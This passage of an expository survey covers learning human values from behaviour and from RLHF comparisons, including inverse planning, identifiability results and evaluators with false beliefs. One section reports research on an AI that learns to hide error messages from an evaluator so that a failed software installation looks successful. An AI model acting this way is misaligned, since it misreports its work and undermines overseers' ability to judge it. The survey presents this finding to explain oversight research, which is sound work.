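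The commuter example works the same way. With $\beta = 2.2$, the rain-hater and the pessimist each carry an umbrella on 90% of ordinary mornings, so those mornings don't help an observer tell them apart. After a forecast of a 0.2 chance of rain, the rain-hater still carries one with probability 0.9, but the pessimist's probability falls to 0.39. Each such morning that a commuter carries an umbrella multiplies the odds that they are the rain-hater by 2.3, and five in a row multiply the odds by about 64.

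*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses this procedure to model observers who don't know the state of the world but are watching an agent who does. If the walker certainly knows whether the near restaurant is open, walking to the far one is evidence that the near one is closed.

Mistakes can make values easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are worth, so their behaviour does not show which reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. But the observer has to know that the person is an optimist to infer their values this way.

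### The hypotheses that behaviour cannot separate

All four hypotheses about the walker assume a planner that usually picks the better option. Each has a negated version, in which the reward is reversed and the planner usually picks the worse option. For example, the negated version of someone who prefers the near restaurant gets $-2$ from eating there, $-1$ from eating at the far one and 0 from a closed door. This person dislikes the near restaurant most and would rather go hungry than eat at either, but makes the same choices as the original.

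Write $p$ for the planner, including its beliefs, $R$ for the reward and $D$ for everything the observer has seen. Then

$$\frac{P(p,R \mid D)}{P(-p,-R \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid p,R)}{P(D \mid -p,-R)} \times \frac{P(p,R)}{P(-p,-R)} = \frac{P(p,R)}{P(-p,-R)}$$

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that both pairs produce the same behaviour, so the likelihoods cancel and the observer's prior odds between the pairs don't change.

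If all eight hypotheses start with a probability of 0.125, the observer learns nothing about which restaurant the walker likes better. Ordinary near-lovers and negated far-lovers both really prefer the near restaurant. After the first walk, their probabilities are 0.18 and 0.32, which add up to 0.5. After the second walk, they are 0.03 and 0.47, which also add up to 0.5.

The observer can avoid this by starting with a probability of 0.99 that the walker usually picks the better option. The probability that the walker prefers the near option then falls to 0.36 and later to 0.07, almost as before. But no walk could have raised or lowered the 0.99, which is a normative assumption in the form of a prior.

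### How people explain one another's choices

Psychologists developed inverse planning largely to model how people understand each other. In the 2000s, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used it to infer an agent's goal from its path, and in 2011 they extended it to infer beliefs and desires together. In the 2011 experiments, people watched animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. There were three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots, and a building hid one spot from the student's starting point. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and had hoped to find that truck there.

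Observers rated how much the student liked each kind of food and what he had expected to find. The model's estimates were close to their ratings for desires and somewhat less close for beliefs. The model allowed the student to have false beliefs about the trucks, but it assumed that he knew the layout, updated his beliefs correctly on what he saw, disliked walking and chose his actions with noisy rationality.

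*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) added a systematic bias, hyperbolic discounting. The agent divides the value of anything $d$ steps in the future by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$ and steps of one day, \$110 in 31 days is worth more than \$100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23), but \$100 today is worth more than \$110 tomorrow (100 against 55). Such an agent can plan to wait for the \$110 and then take the \$100 when day 30 arrives. A "naive" agent does not foresee this reversal, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

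The agents walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. Alice sets out along the shortest path to a vegetarian café but turns into a doughnut shop on the way, even though another branch was closer to where she started. This is a poor route whichever place she prefers. One explanation is that she prefers the café and did not foresee the temptation. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The algorithm calculates the probability of many combinations of beliefs, utilities, discount rate, noise and type of agent, given the path. More explanations are possible without the assumption that the agent knows which places are open. For example, Beth may have taken the longer route because she wrongly thought a noodle shop along it was open.

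Evans and colleagues compared the results with human judgements in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the agent knew the area and showed them earlier trips suggesting a preference for the café. People gave the highest ratings to explanations involving temptation, either giving in to it (Alice) or avoiding it (Beth).
- In the second experiment, 31 people explained a path like Alice's and 40 explained one like Beth's, without knowing what the agent knew. For both paths, the three types of explanation that people gave most often were also the three that the model rated highest. False beliefs and simple preferences did better than temptation.
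- In the third, 50 people saw an agent choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, taking Beth's route to the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. A model without hyperbolic discounting concluded that the agent preferred doughnuts.

The second experiment is the most convincing, because people wrote their own explanations and mentioned the same false beliefs that the model had inferred. The 54% figure has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so it is compatible with an even split. All three experiments use human judgement as the standard of correctness, a standard that Evans and colleagues hope later work will replace. They had to specify the possible biases in advance, so their method would give wrong results for someone with a bias they left out.

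### Learning false beliefs and biases instead of listing them

Many false beliefs are about what one's own actions will do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) try to infer such beliefs from behaviour. They assume that a person chooses nearly optimally given how that person thinks the world works. Their algorithm first uses the person's actions in tasks with known rewards to infer the beliefs that would make those actions sensible. It then holds these beliefs fixed to infer what the person wants in a new task.

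Even when the rewards are known, observing a single task is not enough to identify a person's beliefs. Someone trying to reach a target might believe that every button leads straight to it, and that belief would explain any sequence of presses. Watching the person aim for different targets rules out this explanation. In one simulation with 49 possible targets, the user ignored inertia and so kept overshooting or oscillating around the target. The algorithm correctly inferred that this user expected to stop as soon as they released the controls.

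The researchers also tried an algorithm that learned rewards and beliefs at the same time. It did better than chance but much worse than one that learned the beliefs first. They attribute the worse performance to the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Without help, they usually crashed. Their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game, so the algorithm inferred that they expected slower physics. For each action, the assistance system calculated where the player expected the craft to go under those physics, then fired whichever thrusters would take it there in the real game. Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without it. With help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their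 average agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that the inferred physics was useful for helping the players, but weaker evidence that they believed it. A player who knew exactly how fast the craft would fall but could not react in time might play the same way. Explaining gravity would help a player with a false belief but not one with slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler model because it takes less thought.

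Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner. One of their examples is a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. Noisy rationality does not explain whether the student wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. The researchers trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a map and a reward function and producing a policy. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That still allows the negated pair, so they tried two further assumptions:

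- **Some rewards are known.** The network learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then uses it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others.
- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

They tested both on simulated agents in random mazes. The agents were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each type also had a noisy version. The score is the true reward a helper obtains by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

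| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume that the agent is optimal | 67.0 |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5 |
| Learn both, starting close to optimal | 86.4 |
| Learn both, starting from nothing | 2.6 |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was an imprecise planner. When the agent was optimal, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1, compared with 86.9 for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that the errors from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the biases. These results come from 2019 networks in small mazes, so better networks could change that conclusion.

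Better networks would not remove the problem in the last row of the table. With an optimal agent, the method that started from nothing found a planner and a reward that together predicted 72% of the agent's actions in new mazes, more than any other method. The version that started close to optimal predicted 64%. Yet a helper who used the reward from the method that started from nothing would have achieved almost nothing. Choosing a method by its predictions on new tasks would therefore have favoured the worst split between planner and reward.

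### What a rational agent's behaviour can identify

An observer has to make assumptions because an agent's policy contains far fewer numbers than the rewards and beliefs to be inferred from it. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, a policy contains 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the three actions in each state add up to 1. A reward function contains 30 numbers, one for each action in each state, and beliefs about which state will follow each action can contain another 270. Most of the theory therefore assumes that the agent is rational or noisily rational and that its beliefs about how the world works are correct.

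Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the basic result for a perfectly rational agent in 2000. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, $P_a$ contains those for always taking action $a$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the total discounted reward expected from each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires the policy's action in each state to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes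 the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This picks one reward, but the behaviour does not show that it is the right one.

Amin and Singh set aside the harmless choice of unit and zero point. An observer can remove the rest of the ambiguity by watching the agent in several environments. Suppose a mouse always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or the mouse also gets something from a square $y$ on the way. An experimenter who adds walls to the maze might find that the mouse goes to $y$ when $y$ is 4 steps away and $x$ is 11, which shows that $y$ is also rewarding and roughly how much.

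An experimenter who can design any environment needs only a few to measure an agent's reward for each state. The first environments compare states in pairs to find the best and the worst. In later ones, the agent chooses between staying in a given state and accepting a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Because one environment can contain many such choices, measuring the rewards of 100 states to within 1% of the range would take only about 20 environments. In simulations where the experimenter could only build walls, the best method that used a single maze had an error of more than 5 for at least one state, when the largest reward was 10.

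These results depend on the agent understanding each new environment. A mouse that did not know about a new wall would walk towards $x$ and seem not to care about $y$.

Noisy choices contain more information than perfect ones. A perfectly rational commuter always carries an umbrella whether $pL$ is 2 or 20. A noisily rational commuter with $\beta = 1$ carries it on 73% of mornings when $pL$ is 2 and practically every morning when it is 20. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that watching such an agent in two environments that work differently enough determines the reward up to a constant. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) shows that one environment is enough if the observer already knows the reward for one action in every state, for example that carrying an umbrella always has a reward of $-1$.

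An observer may not need to narrow the agent's reward down to a single function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward partially identifiable when several reward functions fit even unlimited data. They point out that this ambiguity doesn't matter if all of those functions lead to the same decision. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) applies the same idea to statistics. Some quantities that depend on the reward, such as how well the agent would do under another policy, can be the same for every reward function that fits the data.

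*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses when an agent's behaviour reveals enough about its reward function for a helper to use. If the agent is noisily rational, every reward function that fits its behaviour ranks all policies in the same order, provided the helper uses the reward function in the environment where it was learned. If the agent is perfectly rational, the reward functions that fit its behaviour agree on which policies are best but usually rank the others differently.

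These guarantees fail when the environment changes. Suppose an observer watches the rain-hater only when the chance of rain is 0.2. Going without an umbrella reduces the rain-hater's reward by 10 in rain and by nothing on a dry day, so the expected loss is 2. A reward function that subtracts 2 for going without one in any weather fits the observed behaviour just as well. If the rain-hater then moves to a city where the chance of rain is 0.05, the true expected loss falls to 0.5. The rain-hater should now leave the umbrella at home, but a helper using the other reward function would still pack it.

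Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change can cause the largest possible error. For example, a reward of 398 for going without an umbrella in rain and $-102$ for going without one on a dry day also averages $-2$ when the chance of rain is 0.2. At 0.21, the average becomes 3, and the helper concludes that the commuter enjoys going without. Nobody would attribute this reward to a commuter, but that judgement comes from knowledge of people, not from the commuter's behaviour. A small change in how much the agent discounts the future can have the same effect.

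A commuter's false beliefs about the weather can mislead a helper in the same way. Economists sometimes avoid this problem by assuming the values and inferring the beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes 2025 work on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. Given that goal, economists can infer from where the players serve how they think each direction affects their chances. This approach is harder to apply to most commuters, because their goals are harder to guess.

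### People who are still learning

All these methods treat the person's policy as fixed, but people learn. Someone who has just joined a film service may try musicals and war films before discovering that they like thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from this person's choices without seeing how much the person enjoys them. They use two models of the learner.

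A no-regret learner may learn in any way, as long as their mistakes become negligible on average. Suppose that the learner's choice at time $t$ gives them $\Delta_t$ less than the best action would have. After $T$ choices, the total loss must satisfy

$$\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_T \le f(T)$$

where $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. The observer can then do almost as well as the learner by assuming a reward of 1 for whatever the learner did last time and 0 for everything else. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most $1 + f(T)$. With several states, the observer remembers the last action in each one and loses at most one extra unit per state.

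This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the guess is close to the greedy explanation of the commuter, in which people get reward for whatever they do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee much more. A learner who picks the same film genre from the first evening may love that genre and dislike the others, or may enjoy all genres equally, and has no regret in either case. Any method must be badly wrong in one of these cases, and its total error grows in proportion to time.

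The other model is a noisily rational learner whose estimates of the rewards gradually approach the true ones. Such a person continues to choose the less attractive options sometimes, and how often they do so shows how much they like them. If $n$ is the number of options and $p_t(a)$ is the share of past choices that went to option $a$, the observer estimates

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log p_t(a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} \log p_t(a')\right)$$

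which sets the average reward to zero. Suppose that 60% of someone's choices are thrillers, 30% are comedies and 10% are musicals. With $\beta = 1$, the estimated rewards are about 0.83, 0.14 and $-0.96$. A few weeks of experimenting at the start will distort these shares, but less and less as the record gets longer.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks to zero with high probability, once the person has tried every option. If the learner's total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's grows only slightly faster. With several states, the same approach recovers the long-run value of each action in the states the person visits often enough. The bound is weak when the person rarely chooses some option, and the observer must know $\beta$. The researchers also conjecture, but have not proved, a bound on how closely the inferred reward reproduces the person's choice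 probabilities.

In both models, any false beliefs that matter eventually go away. That may be a reasonable assumption for someone choosing films, who finds out each evening whether they enjoyed one. But it excludes the pessimist, who goes on expecting rain half the time when the real chance is 0.2. Carrying the umbrella leaves them worse off by an average of 0.2 a morning for as long as the habit lasts. An observer who assumed that the pessimist was a no-regret learner, and saw them carry the umbrella every morning for a thousand mornings, would conclude that $0.2L$ is at least 1. The observer would therefore think $L$ is at least 5, when it is really 4, and would never advise leaving the umbrella at home.

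## Learning values from comparisons made by people with false beliefs

The pessimist's umbrella habit misleads an observer who can only watch. Someone who can ask questions could instead describe one morning with a soaking and another with an umbrella, and ask the pessimist which is better. Many AI systems learn what people want in a similar way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual version has three steps:

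1. People called evaluators see two short pieces of an AI's behaviour, such as two clips of a robot or two answers to a question, and pick the one they prefer.
2. A program looks for the reward function that makes their choices most likely.
3. Further training adjusts the AI to earn as much of that reward as possible.

The second step needs a model of how evaluators choose. The standard one gives each clip a score, and assumes that an evaluator picks clip $h$ over clip $h'$ with probability

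$$\sigma\big(\text{score}(h) - \text{score}(h')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is noisy rationality with two options. If the scores are equal, the person picks each clip with probability 0.5. If one clip leads by 1, they pick it with probability 0.73, and if it leads by 3, with probability 0.95. The simplest score is the partial return, the total reward within the clip. Paul Christiano and colleagues made it popular in 2017, and *SP3O* (2026) reports that most existing work assumes it.

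### What evaluators add to a clip

People judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen after it ends. Suppose two clips show a commuter's morning up to the front door. In the first, the commuter takes an umbrella, for a reward of $-1$, and in the second, the commuter leaves it behind, for a reward of 0. The rain-hater and the pessimist both expect to lose 2 later by going without it, so each prefers the first clip with probability 0.73. A program that counts only the rewards inside the clips will conclude that carrying an umbrella is worth 1 more than not carrying one, and therefore that both commuters enjoy carrying umbrellas.

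Suppose each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that, with unlimited data, a program that assumes partial return then learns a "reward" for each state that equals the future reward the evaluator expects from it, plus a constant. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and expected future reward.

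Even a slight mixture can be disastrous. Their example has three states, with numbers added here for illustration. An agent starts in a waiting state with a reward of 0, which it has a 1 in 98 chance of leaving at each step. It then moves to a stepping stone with a reward of $-1$, where it can stay or go on to a goal worth 100 before returning to the waiting state. A full cycle takes 100 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. Suppose the learned reward for the stepping stone is 5, because evaluators liked seeing the agent close to the goal. Under the learned reward, the full cycle earns only 1.05 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of $-1$ per step, the worst possible average.

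Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing has this result if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. The theorem covers only this small example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some useful but unpleasant state is easy to stay in.

### Three ways to score a clip

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares partial return with two scores that take the future into account. A clip starts in state $s_0$, contains the actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$ and ends in state $s_T$.

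| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$ |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[Q_*(s_t,a_t) - V_*(s_t)\big]$ |
| Bootstrapped return | The partial return plus $V(s_T)$ |

$V_*(s)$ is the reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it always takes the best action, and $Q_*(s,a)$ is the reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and the best actions after that. (This $Q$ is unrelated to the $Q$ in Jeffrey's theory.) The advantage, $Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$, is 0 for the best action and negative for any other, so cumulative advantage measures how good the decisions in a clip were. Its negative is the clip's regret, which Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed as a model of human choices.

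The bootstrapped return adds the evaluator's own estimate $V$ of what will follow the last state. This estimate can be wrong.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of seven squares, numbered 0 to 6. Each step gives a reward of $-1$, and reaching the treasure on square 6 gives a reward of 10. The robot starts on square 1. Clip A shows it taking one step left, to square 0, and clip B shows it taking two steps right, to square 3. The partial returns are $-1$ and $-2$, so anyone who judged by partial return would prefer A.

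An evaluator who knows that the row has walls at both ends expects 4 from square 0 (six more steps) and 7 from square 3 (three more steps). For this evaluator, clip B has the higher bootstrapped return, 5 against 3. Another evaluator wrongly believes that the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. This evaluator thinks square 0 is one step from the treasure and expects 9 from there, so clip A has the higher bootstrapped return, 8 against 5.

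Both evaluators want the robot to reach the treasure quickly. A program that assumes cumulative advantage and knows about the walls can explain the second evaluator's approval of moving left only by inferring a large reward on the left. A program that assumes bootstrapped return can instead infer that the evaluator assigns a high $V$ to square 0. It can distinguish a high $V$ from a reward because $V$ counts only where a clip ends. If square 0 itself were rewarding, the evaluator would also favor clips in which the robot visits it and comes back.

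### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy give two axioms under which this always works. Both are about lotteries, which here means probability distributions over infinite sequences of states and actions.

- **Reward representation.** Some reward function $r$ expresses the evaluator's preferences between lotteries. The evaluator prefers one lottery to another when its expected total reward is higher, with a discount factor that approaches 1.
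- **Alignment.** The evaluator imagines every clip continuing under some policy $\pi$ and some transition probabilities $P$. They prefer clip $h$ to clip $h'$ exactly when they prefer the lottery that begins with $h$ and continues in this way to the one that begins with $h'$.

$P$ may be false and $\pi$ may be a bad policy, but the long-run share of time that the imagined future spends in each state must not depend on where it starts.

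The Alignment Theorem has two parts. First, some pair $(r, V)$ reproduces all the evaluator's preferences between clips through bootstrapped returns. Second, in every such pair, $r$ also represents the evaluator's preferences between lotteries, so an AI can safely pursue $r$.

For the first part, take the evaluator's true reward function and subtract the average reward per step, $\bar r$, of the future the evaluator imagines. After this subtraction the expected total over an endless future is finite, and it divides into what happens in the clip and what comes after:

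$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[r(s_t,a_t) - \bar r\,\big] + \tilde V(s_T)$$

This is a bootstrapped return. Because the long-run condition makes $\bar r$ the same for every clip, subtracting it does not change which behavior is optimal under a reward function.

The second part shows that no other reward function fits. Suppose that two pairs, $(r,V)$ and $(r',V')$, both reproduce the evaluator's preferences. Consider only clips that end in the same state, so that the value terms cancel. Rescale both reward functions so that the best step is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. If they still differ, they assign different values to some step, say 0.6 and 0.4. Compare a long clip that repeats this step with an equally long clip split evenly between the best and worst steps, which averages 0.5 per step. The two reward functions favour different clips, so they cannot both fit the evaluator's preferences.

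An observer can use the same idea to measure how much a commuter minds getting wet. The observer shows the commuter two clips, each lasting $n$ days and ending in the same way. In one, the commuter carries an umbrella every day, for a loss of $n$. In the other, they never carry one and get soaked once, for a loss of $L$. The rain-hater is indifferent when $n$ is 10 and the pessimist when $n$ is 4, so $L$ is 10 for the rain-hater and 4 for the pessimist. Beliefs about the chance of rain don't affect this comparison, because the clips show the weather. The earlier comparison at the front door gives $pL = 2$ for both, so $p$ is 0.2 for the rain-hater and 0.5 for the pessimist.

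### How many comparisons it takes

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated evaluators who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 by 5 grid and stay there. One knew the robot could not pass through walls. The other thought it could leave the grid on one side and come back on the other, and so put a high value on every corner. Each evaluator compared pairs of random clips, each three states long. The researchers made the task harder by leaving out pairs that ended in the same place.

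The program recovered the same reward function from both evaluators. After about 15,000 comparisons, the typical error was 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. That is about 300 comparisons for each of the 50 numbers the program estimated (a reward and a value for every square). Learning became much slower when the researchers multiplied the evaluator's value estimates by 2, 4 or 8, because expectations about the future then far outweighed the rewards in the clips. Comparing clips with the same last state largely solved this problem.

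These evaluators chose exactly as the method assumes, so the result shows that the calculation works with a practical amount of data, but not that people choose this way.

### What the method assumes

$V$ can absorb anything that depends only on the last state of a clip, including false beliefs about what follows, optimism, and a dislike of how the final picture looks. $V$ doesn't have to match any coherent set of beliefs, which makes the method robust but also means that $V$ is not itself a belief. For example, the rain-hater and the pessimist both have a $V$ of $-2$ at the front door without an umbrella. The method separates their goals from everything else, but working out $p$ requires the further assumption that they are thinking only about rain.

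$V$ can't absorb mistakes about what happens within a clip. Suppose again that 7 of the rain-hater's 10 comes from a false belief that wet clothes cause colds. If the clips end with the commuter dry at home, and the description of that state omits the earlier soaking, the fear of a cold will end up in $r$. The program will report that $L$ is 10, although only 3 of that is a final value.

The program can recover the right reward even from some evaluators who believe in irreversible accidents, although the condition on the long run seems to exclude them. If an evaluator believes that a robot that falls down a shaft stays there forever, and expects a different average reward inside the shaft than outside it, the gap in total reward grows without limit, and no finite $V$ can represent it. But the second half of the proof works for any finite $V$, so it is enough for the evaluator to treat the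 shaft as very bad but not infinitely bad. Marklund and Van Roy get a similar result by adding fictitious states and actions, which lets the theorem cover someone who ignores the future altogether.

The theorem also requires preferences between all sequences of states and actions, including impossible ones, such as a robot that jumps across the grid. Savage's theory has the same weakness. Short, ordinary clips can be enough if the program relies on the formula for $\sigma$, because the frequency of each choice then shows the strength of the preference as well as its direction.

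The method is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result because it assumes most of the planner. It assumes that evaluators choose the clip with the higher bootstrapped return more often than not. Without this assumption, an evaluator with reward $r$ and estimates $V$ who usually picks the clip with the higher return could not be distinguished from one with $-r$ and $-V$ who usually picks the one with the lower return. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that comparisons may still need weaker assumptions than inference from a person's own actions, since a clip shows outcomes and the evaluator can say whether they are good. That seems right for the commuter, who has never been seen choosing to get soaked but can easily say how bad it is.

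The method is safer than the others when nobody knows which score people use. This table, adapted from Marklund and Van Roy's, shows when a program with unlimited data and an accurate model of the environment learns a reward function that fits the evaluator's goals.

| How evaluators really choose | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes cumulative advantage | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
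|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The third row is a serious gap, because people may well choose in that way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on a finding by Knox and colleagues that differences in regret predict people's choices better than differences in total reward. But that finding does not show whether people use cumulative advantage or bootstrapped return. In the experiments, every action had only one possible result. In that case, both scores give the same answer if the two clips start in the same state and the evaluator's beliefs are true.

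The two models differ when a clip shows something the evaluator thought impossible. Suppose the robot on square 0 steps left and hits the wall. An evaluator who judges decisions, and still thinks the row wraps around, approves of the step. An evaluator who judges by bootstrapped return considers the step wasted, because the robot is still on square 0. People who saw this would probably also stop believing that the row wraps around, and neither model allows for that.

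### When evaluators do not see everything

Evaluators can be wrong about what an AI has already done as well as about what will come next. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang and colleagues describe an AI that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The AI can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the evaluator is not suspicious enough of a missing message, training will favour hiding a failed installation over leaving it visible. Conversely, an AI may do worse work than it could in order to give the evaluator evidence of what it did.

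In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Forré propose to correct for such errors with an explicit model of what the evaluator believes. Their model has four parts:

- $\Omega$ is a set of features that might matter. A reward object $R$ gives a number to each.
- $\mathcal V$ is the set of reward objects that the learner considers possible.
- $\Lambda$ turns the reward object into the true worth of each piece of behaviour, $G = \Lambda(R)$.
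- $\mathcal E$ turns it into the worth that the evaluator attributes to each observation, $G_{\mathcal O} = \mathcal E(R)$.

The evaluator prefers observation $o$ to $o'$ with probability $\sigma\big(G_{\mathcal O}(o) - G_{\mathcal O}(o')\big)$. The learner infers $R$ from these choices, then uses $\Lambda$ to find the behaviour's true value.

Suppose an AI writes two programs. Program X is fast but has a hidden flaw. Its speed adds 3 to its value, and the flaw subtracts 8. Program Y is slow but has no flaw. The evaluator does not suspect the flaw in X and prefers X with probability 0.95. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will conclude that X is better by 3, though it is worse by 5. A learner with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs will conclude only that speed adds 3, because the evaluator's choice contains no information about flaws. If the evaluator then compares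 two other programs, one of which has an obvious flaw of the same kind, this learner can infer from that choice that the flaw subtracts 8, and apply that to X.

By the same reasoning, the learner can generally recover the true worth of all behaviour, up to a constant, if any two reward objects in $\mathcal V$ that lead to the same choices also imply the same true worth. Lang and Forré use "ambiguity" for what remains undetermined when this condition fails. With only the comparison between X and Y, the ambiguity is large, because reward objects that assign the flaw a value of $-8$, 0 or 50 all lead to the same choices. The condition also depends on the normative assumption that a flaw is just as bad when nobody has noticed it.

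A learner with a wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs can badly misjudge their values. Suppose it assumes that the evaluator gave the hidden flaw a probability $q$, when they never considered it. To explain the choice of X, the learner must value speed at $3 + 8q$, so it values X relative to Y at $8q - 5$. A small $q$ does little harm, but when $q$ is above 0.625 the learner again prefers the flawed program.

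Lang and Forré propose using a broader model that "covers" the correct one, meaning it can represent every combination of true and apparent worth that the correct model can. In the example, the learner could treat the apparent harm from the flaw in X as another unknown number. The choice between X and Y would then no longer reveal the value of speed, but a comparison between a fast program and a slow one that are both plainly sound would. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, the learner gets the right answer without knowing exactly what the evaluator believed. However, each extra unknown can bring ambiguity back. The first version of the paper also has no theory for a model that only approximately covers the correct one, which is the most anyone could hope for with real people.

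No one could write out a real evaluator's features and beliefs by hand. Lang and Forré tentatively propose adapting a large AI model so that its internal representations mimic evaluators' beliefs. This could work if the model represents the same features as people do, but someone would have to establish that separately.

The learner may also be unable to see the environment's full state. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that must guess the hidden states behind each clip from an imperfect model of the environment. In their analysis, more comparisons reduce only the error due to limited data, so the error due to the imperfect model remains.

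### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Evaluators also have beliefs about the AI itself. Suppose one clip shows a car taking a short road along a cliff edge, and another shows it taking a long road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if the AI will imitate the driving imperfectly, an evaluator who prefers the cliff road may teach it to drive off the edge.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the best possible policy in cumulative advantage with $\pi_{\text{belief}}$, the policy that the evaluator expects the AI to follow. For a given set of clips, the ideal belief is the one that leads the evaluator to make the comparisons that result in the best policy training can produce. It need not be a belief that the AI will be perfect.

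Their theorem limits the harm from a mistaken belief. Suppose that the evaluator's estimate of $Q$ for one action in one state differs from the ideal by $\delta$. If the clips are single steps, the choices contain no random errors, and the trained AI follows every preference, then its expected return satisfies

$$J_{\delta} \ge J_{*} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $J_*$ is the return under the ideal belief and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An evaluator who overrates an action by $\delta$ will wrongly put it first only if it is worse than the best action by less than $\delta$. Each visit to the state therefore costs at most $\delta$, and discounted visits add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a mistake of 0.5 costs no more than 5.

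The paper extends this bound to many mistakes by using the largest $\delta$, but it seems the general bound should be twice as large. An evaluator who underrates the best action by 1 and overrates another by 1 can lose almost 2 at each visit.

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated a robot on a 7 by 7 grid with cliffs. The robot made a random move with some probability, and the evaluator assumed a probability that could differ from the true one. The table gives the average return after training.

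| Evaluator assumes | Robot really 0 | Robot really 0.1 | Robot really 0.3 | Robot really 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

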